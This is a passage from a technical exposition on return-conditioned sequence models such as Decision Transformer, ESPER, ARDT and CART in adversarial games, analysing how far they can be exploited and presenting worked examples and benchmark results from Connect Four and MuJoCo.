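Against the recorded opponent, the order reverses. A averages 4 and B 8/3, so the conditioned policy earns about 3.56, the clone 3.33 and the maximin policy 2.67. Someone who tested all three against this opponent would choose the conditioned policy, which is the easiest to exploit.

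### Asking for less

With these two actions, asking for a lower return of 1 solves the problem. Only B ever returned 1, so the policy then always plays B. This suggests a general rule of asking for the highest return that the player can guarantee.

If we add an action C, which returns −6, 1 or 1 depending on the opponent's reply, then B and C each return 1 two times in three in the data, and A never does. When asked for a return of 1, the policy splits evenly between B and C, so its worst-case expected return is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-6) = -2.5$. B guarantees a return of at least 1, while C returns 1 only if the opponent overlooks the punishing reply, but both kinds of episode get the same label.

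The table lists every return that occurs in the three-action game, with the policy that results from asking for it.

| Request | Plays A | Plays B | Plays C | Worst case | Against the recorded opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| −6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6.00 | −1.33 |
| No request (clone) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1.67 | 1.78 |
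| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

The return a user requests is a poor guide to what the policy earns. None of the four requests produces the maximin policy, though the highest has the best worst case among them. The request for 0 does best against the recorded opponent, because only A ever returned 0.

The rule is also hard to apply, because the user can't know what return the player can guarantee without first solving the game, or at least finding its value.

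### The opponent that fits the request

There is an opponent against whom the conditioned policy gets exactly what the user asked for, and Xiaohang Tang and colleagues identify it in their Theorem 1. Let $h_t$ be the history of the episode up to and including state $s_t$, and let $R$ be the return of the whole episode. The conditioned policy is

$$\pi_z(a_t \mid h_t) = P_\mathcal{D}(a_t \mid h_t, R = z).$$

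The theorem makes an assumption about how the game moves from state to state:

$$T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t) = P_\mathcal{D}(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, b_t, R = z).$$

On the left are the true transition probabilities, and on the right are the frequencies in the episodes that reached $z$. Once both players' actions are known, learning that the episode ended with return $z$ must not change the odds of the next state. Suppose also that the opponent at test time plays

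$$\nu_{\text{test}}(b_t \mid h_t, a_t) = P_\mathcal{D}(b_t \mid h_t, a_t, R = z).$$

Then, for any $z$ that the recorded players had some chance of reaching from the starting state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_z,\,\nu_{\text{test}}}\big[D(R, z)\big] = 0,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the return achieved and the return requested. In words, the conditioned policy meets its target if the test opponent plays as the recorded opponents did in the episodes that reached that target.

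In the proof, the probability of a whole episode is the product, over its steps, of the probabilities of the player's action, the opponent's reply and the transition. Under the two conditions, each factor equals its frequency among the recorded episodes with return $z$. The product is therefore the distribution of those episodes, all of which have return $z$.

Games without chance, such as chess and Go, satisfy the transition assumption automatically. Dice games usually violate it, because lucky rolls are more common in episodes with high returns. (For games that have both dice and an opponent, Xiaohang Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, use labels that average over the dice but assume the worst about the replies.)

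In the two-action game with a request for 6, the opponent in the theorem answers A with one of the two replies worth 6, and B with the only reply worth 6. No opponent could be more helpful to the player. The theorem's guarantee covers the behaviour opponent only as it played in the games that went well for the player. The behaviour opponent replied at random, and against it the policy earns 3.56 instead of 6, so Xiaohang Tang and colleagues seem too generous in reading their theorem as a guarantee against that opponent.

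The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it does not by itself prove that the policy fails against other opponents. In a game where the opponent's replies made no difference, the policy would meet its target against everyone. The two-action game shows that the policy can fail.

The recorded opponent and the opponent in the theorem can differ much more in a longer game. Suppose a game has five steps, and at each step the player either passes and scores 0, or gambles and scores 1 if the opponent blunders and −1 otherwise. The recorded player gambled half the time, and the recorded opponent blundered 10 per cent of the time. A return of 5 requires five gambles and five blunders, which happens about once in 3.2 million episodes. If a policy is asked for a return of 5, it gambles on the first step with certainty, as if the opponent always blundered.

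If the opponent does not blunder, the player receives −1 and the program raises the next request from 5 to 6, with four steps left. No recorded episode has that label, even though the recordings contain every state and every action. A single competent reply is therefore enough to take the request outside the data, which then no longer determine what the policy does. A network that keeps gambling loses 0.8 a step on average, even against the recorded opponent.

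### Luck without an opponent

Return conditioning has the same weakness in games of pure chance, where researchers studied it first. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a gambling problem with three actions. The first returns 5 or −15 with equal chances, the second returns 1 or −6 with equal chances, and the third always returns 1. The recorded player chose among them at random. A policy asked for 5 always takes the first gamble, which averages −5. A policy asked for 1 takes the second gamble a third of the time, because half of those gambles returned 1, and its average is

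$$\tfrac13 \cdot (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 \approx -0.17.$$

More data do not help, since this is already the result for unlimited data.

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy reliably reaches a target if and only if the target carries no information about the environment's randomness:

$$P_\mathcal{D}(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P_\mathcal{D}(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, R = z).$$

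Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper is closely related to the condition of Paster and colleagues, but it separates the opponent's replies from the transitions. If the opponent counts as part of the environment, the condition also applies to the replies. Most competitive games violate it, because a large win is good evidence that the opponent replied badly.

Other road users can be a source of luck too. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car following another car that brakes hard half the time and speeds away the other half. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen, and it earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. When asked for the highest return in the data, a Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. It averaged 28.5, compared with 58.0 for a plain clone.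 When asked for a return based on the best recorded controller's average, it avoided the crashes and earned 68.9. With a hand-tuned request it earned 73.4, while the best recorded controller earned 78.6.

The harm was less clear in the same team's more realistic driving tests. On one benchmark, the policy asked for the maximum return completed 92.0 per cent of its routes and the clone completed 95.3 per cent, a difference smaller than the policy's variation between training runs. On another, the policy outscored the clone 63.4 to 51.7. How much an optimistic request harms performance evidently depends on how often the good outcomes in the data were due to luck.

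### Conditioning on the average return

The remedy of Paster and colleagues, a method called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes in which the player behaved in the same way. It has three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Training rewards the network if an episode's cluster helps to predict the player's actions, and penalises it if the cluster helps a second network to predict what the environment does next. A cluster of lucky wins would fail on the second count, because membership would reveal how the gamble turned out.
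2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the recordings as usual, with these averages in place of the original returns.

In the gambling problem, each cluster ideally contains all the episodes with one action, so the labels become −5, −2.5 and 1. With a target of 1, the policy then always picks the safe action. ESPER averaged 1.0 on this problem, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with its best target. On a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with random new tiles, ESPER reached the goal 81 per cent of the time and the Decision Transformer 57 per cent. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded frames than with 250,000.

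Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, state the principle behind such methods, which is that a policy should maximise over what it controls and take expectations over what it does not. In their example, one action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, while another always returns 10. Conditioning on 100 picks the first action, which is worth only 1 on average. Their own method conditions on a learned code for the player's future behaviour. Training removes any information the code holds about future rewards and states beyond what the history already contains. They object that ESPER still uses a return as its label, so two very different behaviours with the same average return get the same label and the policy mixes them, much as the request for 1 mixed B and C.

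### Why averaging does not handle an opponent who adapts

Averages handle chance because the dice at test time are the same dice. The label that ESPER aims for in a one-step game is

$$\bar R(a) = \sum_b \nu_\mathcal{D}(b \mid a)\, r(a, b).$$

If $b$ is the result of a roll, $\nu_\mathcal{D}$ contains the true odds, and $\bar R(a)$ is what the action will earn on average in the future. But if $b$ is an opponent's reply, $\nu_\mathcal{D}$ describes the habits of the recorded opponents. A different opponent has other habits, and an exploiter chooses its replies after studying the policy.

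In the two-action game, the average returns are 4 for A and 8/3 for B. A policy asked for 4 always plays A, and an opponent who has noticed this always picks the reply worth 0. The worst-case return is then 0, compared with 1/3 for ordinary return conditioning and 1/2 for cloning. Averaging removes the effect of luck, but it also removes the small chance of playing B that protected the conditioned policy.

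How badly averaging fails depends on how weak the recorded opponent was. Suppose it had answered A with the punishing reply a fraction $p$ of the time and still answered B at random. The average return for A would be $6(1-p)$, which is below 8/3 when $p$ exceeds 5/9. Averaging would then pick B, the maximin choice. If the recorded opponent had always chosen its best reply, A would always have returned 0 and B would have returned 1, so even ordinary return conditioning, asked for the highest return in the data, would have picked B.

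ESPER's result in Connect Four does not contradict this, because its opponent followed the same fixed random rule in the recordings and in the test. ESPER averaged 0.99, where 1 means winning every game, against an opponent that failed 20 per cent of the time to place a piece in the rightmost column. Xiaohang Tang and colleagues also tested ESPER on a version of the gambling problem where an adversary picks the outcome. They found that it still played safe, but only because the safe action also has the highest average return.

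An opponent who adapts calls for a different calculation. Villaflor and colleagues argue that in adversarial games, a player often wants the action whose worst possible future has the highest return. In support, they cite work by Ozair and others on MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model of the game. When the planner treated the other chess player as an unknown part of the environment, it played drastically worse than it did with ordinary two-player search.

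Choosing the action with the best minimum return can also be too cautious. A driver who assumed that every other car would do the most harmful thing possible would never drive. In the two-action game, always playing B against the recorded opponent returns 1.33 less per game than always playing A. Averaging is the right choice if the opponents at test time will be the recorded ones. The reason to use the minimum is that an opponent may look for weaknesses in the policy.

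### When return conditioning is optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to its target under three conditions, which they state for a single agent with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the requested return has probability at least $\alpha$ in the data.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state leads to one particular reward and next state, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
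- **Consistency.** The request falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If $\epsilon = 0$ and the request equals the best return that any policy can achieve, the conditioned policy is optimal.

Applying the theorem to a game requires treating the opponent as part of the environment. Near-determinism then means that the recorded opponent almost always answered a given move the same way, and "the best return that any policy can achieve" means the best return against that opponent. Suppose the recorded opponent in the two-action game always used its second reply. Then A always returned 6 and B always returned 1. All three conditions hold with $\epsilon = 0$, and a policy asked for 6 always plays A. This policy is optimal by the theorem's standard,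 but its worst-case return is 0. So even when return conditioning works perfectly, it finds a best response to the recorded opponent, which can be easy to exploit if that opponent was weak.

The conditions are also hard to meet. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the only possible returns are a win and a loss, and asking for either leads to poor play. For example, one action might win 90 per cent of the time but be chosen in only 10 per cent of the recorded episodes, while the other wins 10 per cent of the time and is chosen in the rest. The two actions are then equally common among the recorded wins, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A policy asked for a win therefore picks each action half the time and wins 50 per cent of its games, and a policy asked for a loss wins even fewer, although always choosing the first action would win 90 per cent.

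Coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the only requested returns that favour the better first action occur in fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ recorded episodes, or fewer than one in ten billion for $H = 20$. High returns that depend on a series of blunders become rare in the same way, as in the five-step gambling game.

### Conservative improvement against a fixed opponent

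In the win-or-lose counterexample, return conditioning falls well short of the best policy but does much better than cloning, which wins only 18 per cent of the time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this improvement over cloning is to be expected. He studies success conditioning, which means imitating the recorded actions from episodes that ended in success. Return conditioning is a special case if success means reaching the requested return.

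Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$ in state $s$ when the recorded player makes all the later choices, and let $V(s)$ be its average over the recorded player's actions. Russo defines the action-influence at a state as

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2,$$

with the standard deviation taken over the recorded player's choices. It is large if the choice of action made a big difference to the chance of success. He proves that $\mathcal{I}(s)$ equals two other quantities exactly. One is the relative gain in the chance of success from using the new policy for a single step. The other is the size of the change in the policy, measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows quickly if the new policy favours actions that the recorded player rarely took.

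These equalities make success conditioning conservative. Among all policies within a certain distance of the recorded one, it finds the one with the largest first-order improvement, and the data determine that distance. From any state, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the recorded one. When the results disappoint, it is usually because the policy changes little. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the recorded player chose them equally often, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible improvement.

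Suppose success in the two-action game means a return of 6. Then $Q$ is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, $V$ is 1/2, and the standard deviation of $Q$ is 1/6, so the action-influence is $\left(\tfrac{1/6}{1/2}\right)^2 = \tfrac19$. The conditioned policy succeeds with probability $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac59$, up from 1/2, a relative gain of 1/9, which equals the action-influence.

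The guarantee concerns the chance of success as the user defines it, and a higher chance of success may not mean a higher average return. In the five-step gambling game, a policy that always gambles is far more likely than the recorded player to get a return of 5, but it loses 4 on average against the recorded opponent. Russo analyses this mismatch with a simulated choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 and tend to produce very high or very low rewards, while one reliably produces about 0.9. Defining success as a fairly high reward helps the policy find the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the policy shifts towards the volatile options, and its average reward falls below the recorded player's. In a competitive game, the volatile actions include those whose return depends most on the opponent's reply.

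The proofs assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the next state with the same probabilities. In a game, those probabilities include the opponent's replies, so the guarantee holds only while the opponent keeps playing as recorded. Suppose that a new opponent in the two-action game allows a return of 6 with probability $p$ after A and $q$ after B. The clone then succeeds with probability $(p+q)/2$ and the conditioned policy with probability $(2p+q)/3$. The difference is

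$$\frac{2p+q}{3} - \frac{p+q}{2} = \frac{p-q}{6}.$$

Conditioning helps as long as A still succeeds more often than B. If the opponent always punishes A but still answers B with the reply worth 6, conditioning lowers the success rate from 1/2 to 1/3.

The same algebra works for any one-step game. If $Q_{\text{new}}(a)$ is what action $a$ earns against the new opponent, in successes or in points, then conditioning changes the policy's result by

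$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \beta}\big(Q(a),\, Q_{\text{new}}(a)\big)}{V}.$$

The covariance is positive if the actions that worked against the recorded opponent also tend to work against the new one. This is probably true of most ordinary opponents in most games, since a good chess move is good against nearly everyone. It would explain why return-conditioned policies often do well against opponents missing from their training data. An exploiter makes the covariance negative by punishing the actions that worked against the recorded opponent.

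Repeating success conditioning makes the policy easier to exploit. Russo notes that each round, run on new episodes from the latest policy, improves the policy or leaves it unchanged. In the two-action game, each round against the recorded opponent doubles the odds of playing A. Over three rounds, the success rate rises from 1/2 to 5/9, 3/5 and then 17/27, while the worst-case return falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/9. With further rounds, the success rate approaches 2/3 and the worst-case return approaches 0.

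## Relabelling the data with worst-case returns

A return label depends partly on how well the behaviour opponent replied. One remedy is to keep the recorded actions but relabel each with its minimax return, which is the return the player gets when the opponent picks its most harmful replies and the player answers as well as possible. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT), developed by Xiaohang Tang and colleagues, estimates minimax returns from the recordings, replaces the original labels with them and then trains an ordinary Decision Transformer.

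In the game, action A returned 0, 6 or 6, depending on the opponent's reply, and action B returned 1, 1 or 6. After relabelling, every episode with A is labelled 0 and every episode with B is labelled 1, whatever the opponent's reply was. Action C, which returned −6, 1 or 1, is labelled −6. A request for a return of 1 now selects only episodes with B, whereas with the original labels it selected episodes with both B and C.

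### The new label

Let $h$ be the history up to and including the current state, $a$ the player's action and $b$ the opponent's reply. The ideal label $W$ satisfies

$$W(h,a) = \min_{b \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( r + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a' \in \mathcal{D}} W(h',a')\big] \Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $h'$ the history that includes it. The minimum and maximum run only over actions that the recordings contain in that situation.

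The maximum matters in games with several steps. Suppose the most harmful reply to some move leaves the player a choice between a return of 4 and a return of −2, and the recorded player usually chose −2. In the original labels, this later mistake lowers the return assigned to the first move, while the minimax label for that move is 4. ARDT can therefore learn a good opening from a game that the player lost, and a good continuation from another game.

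Relabelling doesn't fill gaps in the data, though. If the recorded opponents never found the reply that refutes a move, the minimum doesn't include its result and the label is too high. Some methods lower their estimates where data are scarce, but Xiaohang Tang and colleagues left out this adjustment because they considered its strength hard to tune.

### A soft minimum and maximum

In a large game most histories occur only once, so the program cannot simply list the replies to each and take the lowest. ARDT uses expectile regression instead, a variant of least squares from econometrics. Its loss is

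$$L_\alpha(u) = \big|\alpha - \mathbf{1}(u>0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = \text{prediction} - \text{target},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u>0)$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$ this is ordinary least squares, and the best prediction is the mean of the targets. With $\alpha = 0.01$, errors on the high side weigh 99 times as much as errors on the low side, so the prediction settles near the lowest target. With $\alpha = 0.99$ it settles near the highest. The prediction reaches the exact minimum or maximum only in the limit, as $\alpha$ goes to 0 or 1.

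For the two-action game with a random opponent, the loss has an exact solution:

$$W(A) = \frac{12\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad W(B) = \frac{2+4\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.01$ the labels are 0.12 and 1.03, close to the true worst cases of 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ they are the averages, 4 and 2.67, so the wrong action has the higher label. The two labels are equal at $\alpha = 1/8$.

The soft minimum also depends on how often a reply occurs, so a refutation that is rare in the data can have too little influence on the label. If the recorded opponent had played the punishing reply to A in only one game in a hundred, A's label at $\alpha = 0.01$ would be 3 instead of 0, and the policy would choose A.

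### Training the two networks

ARDT trains two value networks in alternation. $W(h,a)$ estimates the value of an action before the opponent replies, and $Q(h,a,b)$ estimates it afterwards. Their losses are

$$\ell(W) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\alpha}\big(W(h,a) - Q(h,a,b)\big)\big],$$

$$\ell(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{1-\alpha}\big(Q(h,a,b) - r - W(h',a')\big)\big],$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$. The first loss moves $W$ towards the lowest value among the recorded replies. The second moves $Q$ towards the reward plus the highest value among the player's recorded next actions.

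Both networks first fit the original returns, which gives them accurate values for the end of the game. The alternating updates then carry worst-case information backwards from the last step to the first. After the values settle, the program replaces the return-to-go at every step with $W(h,a)$, and a Decision Transformer trains on the relabelled episodes with its usual loss. At test time the user asks for a high return, as before.

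The requested return may not match any label. In the team's version of the two-action game, no action has a minimax return above 1, but the team requested a return of 6. The result therefore depended on how the network extrapolated, and the network chose B 99.94 per cent of the time.

### Three small games

Xiaohang Tang and colleagues first tested ARDT where its assumptions hold. They recorded 100,000 episodes of random play in each of three short games, enough to include every possible episode. The test opponent saw each action and then replied optimally.

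In the first game, where the best possible guarantee is 1, ARDT's expected worst-case return was 0.9994. An ordinary Decision Transformer got 0.46, and one conditioned on average returns got 0.0002. The second game was the gambling problem with an adversary choosing the outcomes, so the worst cases for the three actions were −15, −6 and 1. ARDT took the safe action. The Decision Transformer fell short of 1 even with a target return of exactly 1, and did worse as the target rose towards 5.

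In the third game, which had several stages, only ARDT reached the equilibrium return when conditioned on a high target return. This advantage disappeared against an opponent that moved at random a fifth of the time, with ARDT averaging 5.21 and the Decision Transformer 5.19.

### Connect Four

Connect Four is a harder test because any dataset covers only a small part of the game. The team mixed random moves with those of a program that solves the game, so a "30% optimal" player uses the solver's move 30 per cent of the time and otherwise moves at random. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the learned policy always moves first.

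The return used to label a game depends heavily on the opponent. In the recordings, players who were 30% optimal averaged 0.49 against opponents who were 10% optimal, and −0.23 against opponents who were 50% optimal. In a first round of tests using recordings of similarly weak play, ARDT outscored the Decision Transformer, most clearly when the test opponent was stronger than the one in the recordings.

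Those datasets contained few long winning games, which might have limited the Decision Transformer's performance, so the team trained all three methods on a mixture of near-random play and play in which both sides were 90% optimal. The table gives the average returns and their spreads.

| Test opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.11 |
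| 50% optimal | −0.28 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.22 |
| 70% optimal | −0.57 ± 0.06 | −0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.09 |
| 100% optimal | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.98 ± 0.01 | −1.00 ± 0.00 |

ARDT clearly beat the Decision Transformer against the three imperfect opponents. Its lead over ESPER, which conditions on average returns, is clear only against the 70% optimal opponent, because the spreads overlap in the first two rows. Against the 50% optimal opponent, ARDT's spread of 0.22 is twice its average.

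All three methods failed against the optimal player, and ARDT lost every game. The first player in Connect Four can force a win, so the value of the game is 1, while ARDT guarantees only −1. Its exploitability is therefore 2, the largest the game allows. Relabelling made the policy better against fairly strong opponents but did not reduce its exploitability. One probable reason is that a single wrong move can lose the forced win, and a million recorded moves do not cover most positions.

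### When the worst case is too cautious

The team also varied $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.01. In the small games with an optimal opponent, a smaller $\alpha$ was safer. In Connect Four against the 50% optimal opponent, results first improved as $\alpha$ fell, then got worse. At 0.01 the policy played too cautiously but still did better than the Decision Transformer.

This may be because every Connect Four position is a win, a tie or a loss under perfect play, so the exact minimax label of every move in a lost position is −1, whether the move sets a trap or loses at once. A softer minimum distinguishes these moves because it gives some credit for replies that the opponent may miss, and an opponent who moves at random half the time misses many of them.

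Agents that train against an adversary have a related problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) points out that a pure worst-case adversary may keep pushing a simulated robot into states it can't recover from, where it learns little. Its method, RACER, makes the adversary sensitive to risk, so that it no longer seeks only the worst outcome. ARDT's $\alpha$ allows a similar compromise, but the user has to set $\alpha$ without knowing how strong the opponent will be.

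### Simulated robots

The largest tests used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and Halfcheetah. At every step, a weighted sum of the player's force and an adversary's moves the robot. The recordings combined play by agents that had trained with such adversaries and a low, medium or high share of more random play. The three robots and three shares gave nine datasets, each with 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

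Each policy then faced eight adversaries, and the table shows its worst return among them, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, low | 112 ± 63 | 67 ± 6 | **478 ± 220** |
| Hopper, medium | 330 ± 287 | 103 ± 12 | **482 ± 84** |
| Hopper, high | 299 ± 320 | 63 ± 12 | **332 ± 187** |
| Walker2D, low | **430 ± 32** | 381 ± 157 | 406 ± 40 |
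| Walker2D, medium | 391 ± 21 | 427 ± 30 | **508 ± 62** |
| Walker2D, high | 413 ± 55 | **503 ± 31** | 493 ± 109 |
| Halfcheetah, low | 1416 ± 49 | **1692 ± 63** | 1509 ± 34 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 1229 ± 171 | **1726 ± 112** | 1595 ± 138 |
| Halfcheetah, high | 1493 ± 33 | 1700 ± 33 | **1766 ± 151** |

ARDT has the best worst case in five of the nine datasets, ESPER in three and the Decision Transformer in one. Several of these leads are within the spread. In the third row, for example, ARDT leads by 33 points, but the Decision Transformer's spread is 320. The evidence for ARDT is strongest in Hopper with little random play, where its worst case is more than four times the next best.

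The ranking also depends on whether the transformers see the adversary's past actions. In the main tests they did not, though the states and rewards largely reveal those actions anyway. When Xiaohang Tang and colleagues added the actions to the input, each method came first in three datasets. The advantage in the main tests is probably not large, since such a small change removed it.

The results look better than a user could expect, for two reasons. The team tried the same set of requested returns for every method and reported the best result, but a user facing an unknown adversary couldn't choose the request that way. The adversaries were also fixed in advance rather than trained against the finished policies, so one trained to exploit them would be a stricter test.

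ARDT was also at a disadvantage here because its value networks went through only 50 rounds of updates, too few to carry worst-case information back through 1,000 steps. Its labels therefore lay somewhere between ordinary returns and true minimax returns.

ARDT's robustness seems to have reduced its performance only slightly when there was no adversary, though the evidence comes from only one dataset. On Hopper data with a high share of random play, ARDT averaged 747 and the Decision Transformer averaged 809, a difference well within the variation between runs.

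### When transitions are random

ARDT's ideal label averages over random next states, but its training loss does not. The loss for $Q$ takes a soft maximum of $r + W(h',a')$ over the recordings. That quantity can be high because the player chose a good next action or because chance led to a good next state. The soft maximum favours both, as if the player could choose the next state as well as the action.

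Kostrikov, Nair and Levine had already described this flaw for single agents in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Their method, which inspired ARDT's use of expectiles, estimates the value of the best recorded action without evaluating actions outside the data. They noticed that a high target might be only a "lucky" sample that happened to land in a good state. They therefore used a separate network to estimate the maximum over actions, and ordinary squared error to average over next states.

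In October 2025 Xiaohang Tang, Cheng and Kumar applied the same repair to ARDT and called the result the Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (CART). It adds a third network, $V(s)$, for the value of a state before the player moves. The losses are now

$$\ell(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(Q(s,a,b) - r - V(s')\big)^2\big],$$

$$\ell(W) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_\alpha\big(W(s,a) - Q(s,a,b)\big)\big],$$

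$$\ell(V) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{1-\alpha}\big(V(s) - W(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The soft maximum now covers only the player's own actions, and the soft minimum only the opponent's replies. Squared error averages over chance, the only remaining source of variation. The Decision Transformer then trains on $W$ as before.

Their example is a game in which two safe actions always return 8. After the risky action, the opponent has two replies. One leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the player can get at most 5, and with probability 0.1 to a state where the player can get 15. The other reply always leads to the state worth 15. An optimal opponent chooses the first, which leaves the player with

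$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 6.$$

CART correctly labels the risky action 6 and the safe actions 8. ARDT's exact label for the risky action would be 15, because a next state worth 15 occurs in the data after either reply. Even the soft version's label, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and random recorded play, would be about 12.4. A policy that follows ARDT's labels takes the risky action and gets at most 6 on average.

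ARDT did well in the one small test with random transitions in its original paper. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or below, its average return was about 0.9, against 0.49 for the Decision Transformer and 0.11 for ESPER. But in that game the better action led to the better branch nine times in ten, and otherwise to the same branch as the other action, so overestimating its chance of reaching the better branch would not have changed the choice. CART's game is a stronger test, because a rare payoff there makes the worse action look better.

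CART had the highest average worst-case return, and the least variation, across that game and four variants of it. The team also tested CART on a three-stage game with two actions per player. All of these are small synthetic games, and the recordings of the two-stage games contained every possible episode. CART has no results yet on Connect Four, on the simulated robots or on any game whose recordings have poor coverage.

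### Simultaneous moves

ARDT and CART both compute the worst reply to each action separately. This is correct when the opponent sees the action before replying, because randomising then gives the player no protection. When both players choose at once, it can discard all the information the player needs to randomise well.

The definition of the label is enough to show the problem in rock-paper-scissors. Every throw loses to one of the others, so relabelling gives every recorded throw the same label, −1. Conditioning on a constant label has no effect, so the policy copies the recorded players, including their biases. If they throw rock half the time, the policy is the same as the plain clone, with an exploitability of 0.25.

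The result may be worse with a soft minimum. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and with rock-favouring opponents in the data, the labels are about −0.951 for paper, −0.961 for rock and −0.985 for scissors. If the network can distinguish these labels, a policy conditioned on a high return always plays paper. It then loses every round to an opponent who plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1.

The general relation, for a one-step game with reward $r(a,b)$, is

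$$\max_a \min_b r(a,b) \;\le\; \max_\mu \min_b \sum_a \mu(a)\, r(a,b).$$

The left side is the best payoff that a single action can guarantee, and the right side is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors they are −1 and 0. The labels contain only the worst case of each row of the payoff table, but the optimal mixture depends on the whole table. By contrast, *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies learning from recordings in games with simultaneous moves and treats each player's policy as a distribution over actions from the start.

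Hidden information causes a similar problem. Xiaohang Tang, Cheng and Kumar suggest poker as a next step for CART, including Kuhn poker, a tiny version with three cards. If the program computes the worst reply for a history that includes the player's own card, it in effect assumes the opponent has seen that card. Every bluff is then labelled with the return it gets when the opponent calls. A policy asked for a high return would never bluff, although the second player in Kuhn poker must sometimes bluff to play an equilibrium. Poker would therefore need a different label as well as more data.

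### Sequence models that randomise

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to robust sequence models, centred on randomness. It studies a one-step game that two players repeat for $T$ rounds. A model predicts the opponent's next action from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word, and the player responds to the prediction. The model is not conditioned on a return.

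They measure safety by regret, which is how much more the player would have earned per round by always playing the single action that turned out best. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever sequence the opponent throws, at least one shape would have earned a total of 0 or more. A player whose regret shrinks towards zero therefore cannot lose on average in the long run, which is the maximin guarantee.

Always playing the best response to the prediction doesn't achieve this. Mohri and colleagues prove that for any predictor, some payoffs and some sequence of opponent actions leave such a player with substantial regret, because a player without randomness is predictable. They therefore randomize the response, giving better actions higher probability. The player also follows the original model only until its regret exceeds that of a safe fallback by a set margin, and uses the fallback from then on.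 The fallback predicts each action in proportion to how often the opponent has used it so far.

When the opponent behaves as in the training data, regret rarely gets high enough to trigger the switch, so the model's play barely changes. For a game with $|A|$ actions, the distance between the old and new models' distributions over whole games is at most $|A|/T^{c}$. The designer chooses $c$, and a larger value means tolerating more regret before the switch. The method requires a long memory. If the model can use only the last $T/2$ rounds, some predictors can't be made safe without noticeably changing their predictions. Giving the new model a longer memory than the original solves this, and regret then falls roughly as one over the square root of the extra length.

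The team also trained small transformers on sequences of zeros and ones. In the training data, ones made up a third of the first half of each sequence and two thirds of the second. The robust version had vanishing regret on all eight random processes tested. On the process from the training data, it still beat the best fixed guess by about 0.16 a round, as the original model did. None of the eight processes was an opponent looking for a weakness, so only the theorems support the claim that the robust version is protected against one.

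The method cannot simply replace ARDT's labels, because it needs to know the payoffs and covers a single game repeated many times, in which a bad round doesn't leave the player in a worse position for the next. In Connect Four, the game may already be lost by the time regret has revealed a strong opponent.

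## Solving the game from a fixed dataset

Minimax relabelling discards information in games with simultaneous moves. If the dataset records rewards, a program can instead estimate the payoff of every combination of actions and compute an equilibrium of the estimated game, which may involve choosing actions at random. Researchers call this offline learning when the program has only the recordings and can't play more games. How well it works depends on which combinations of actions the recordings contain.

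### Two games with the same data

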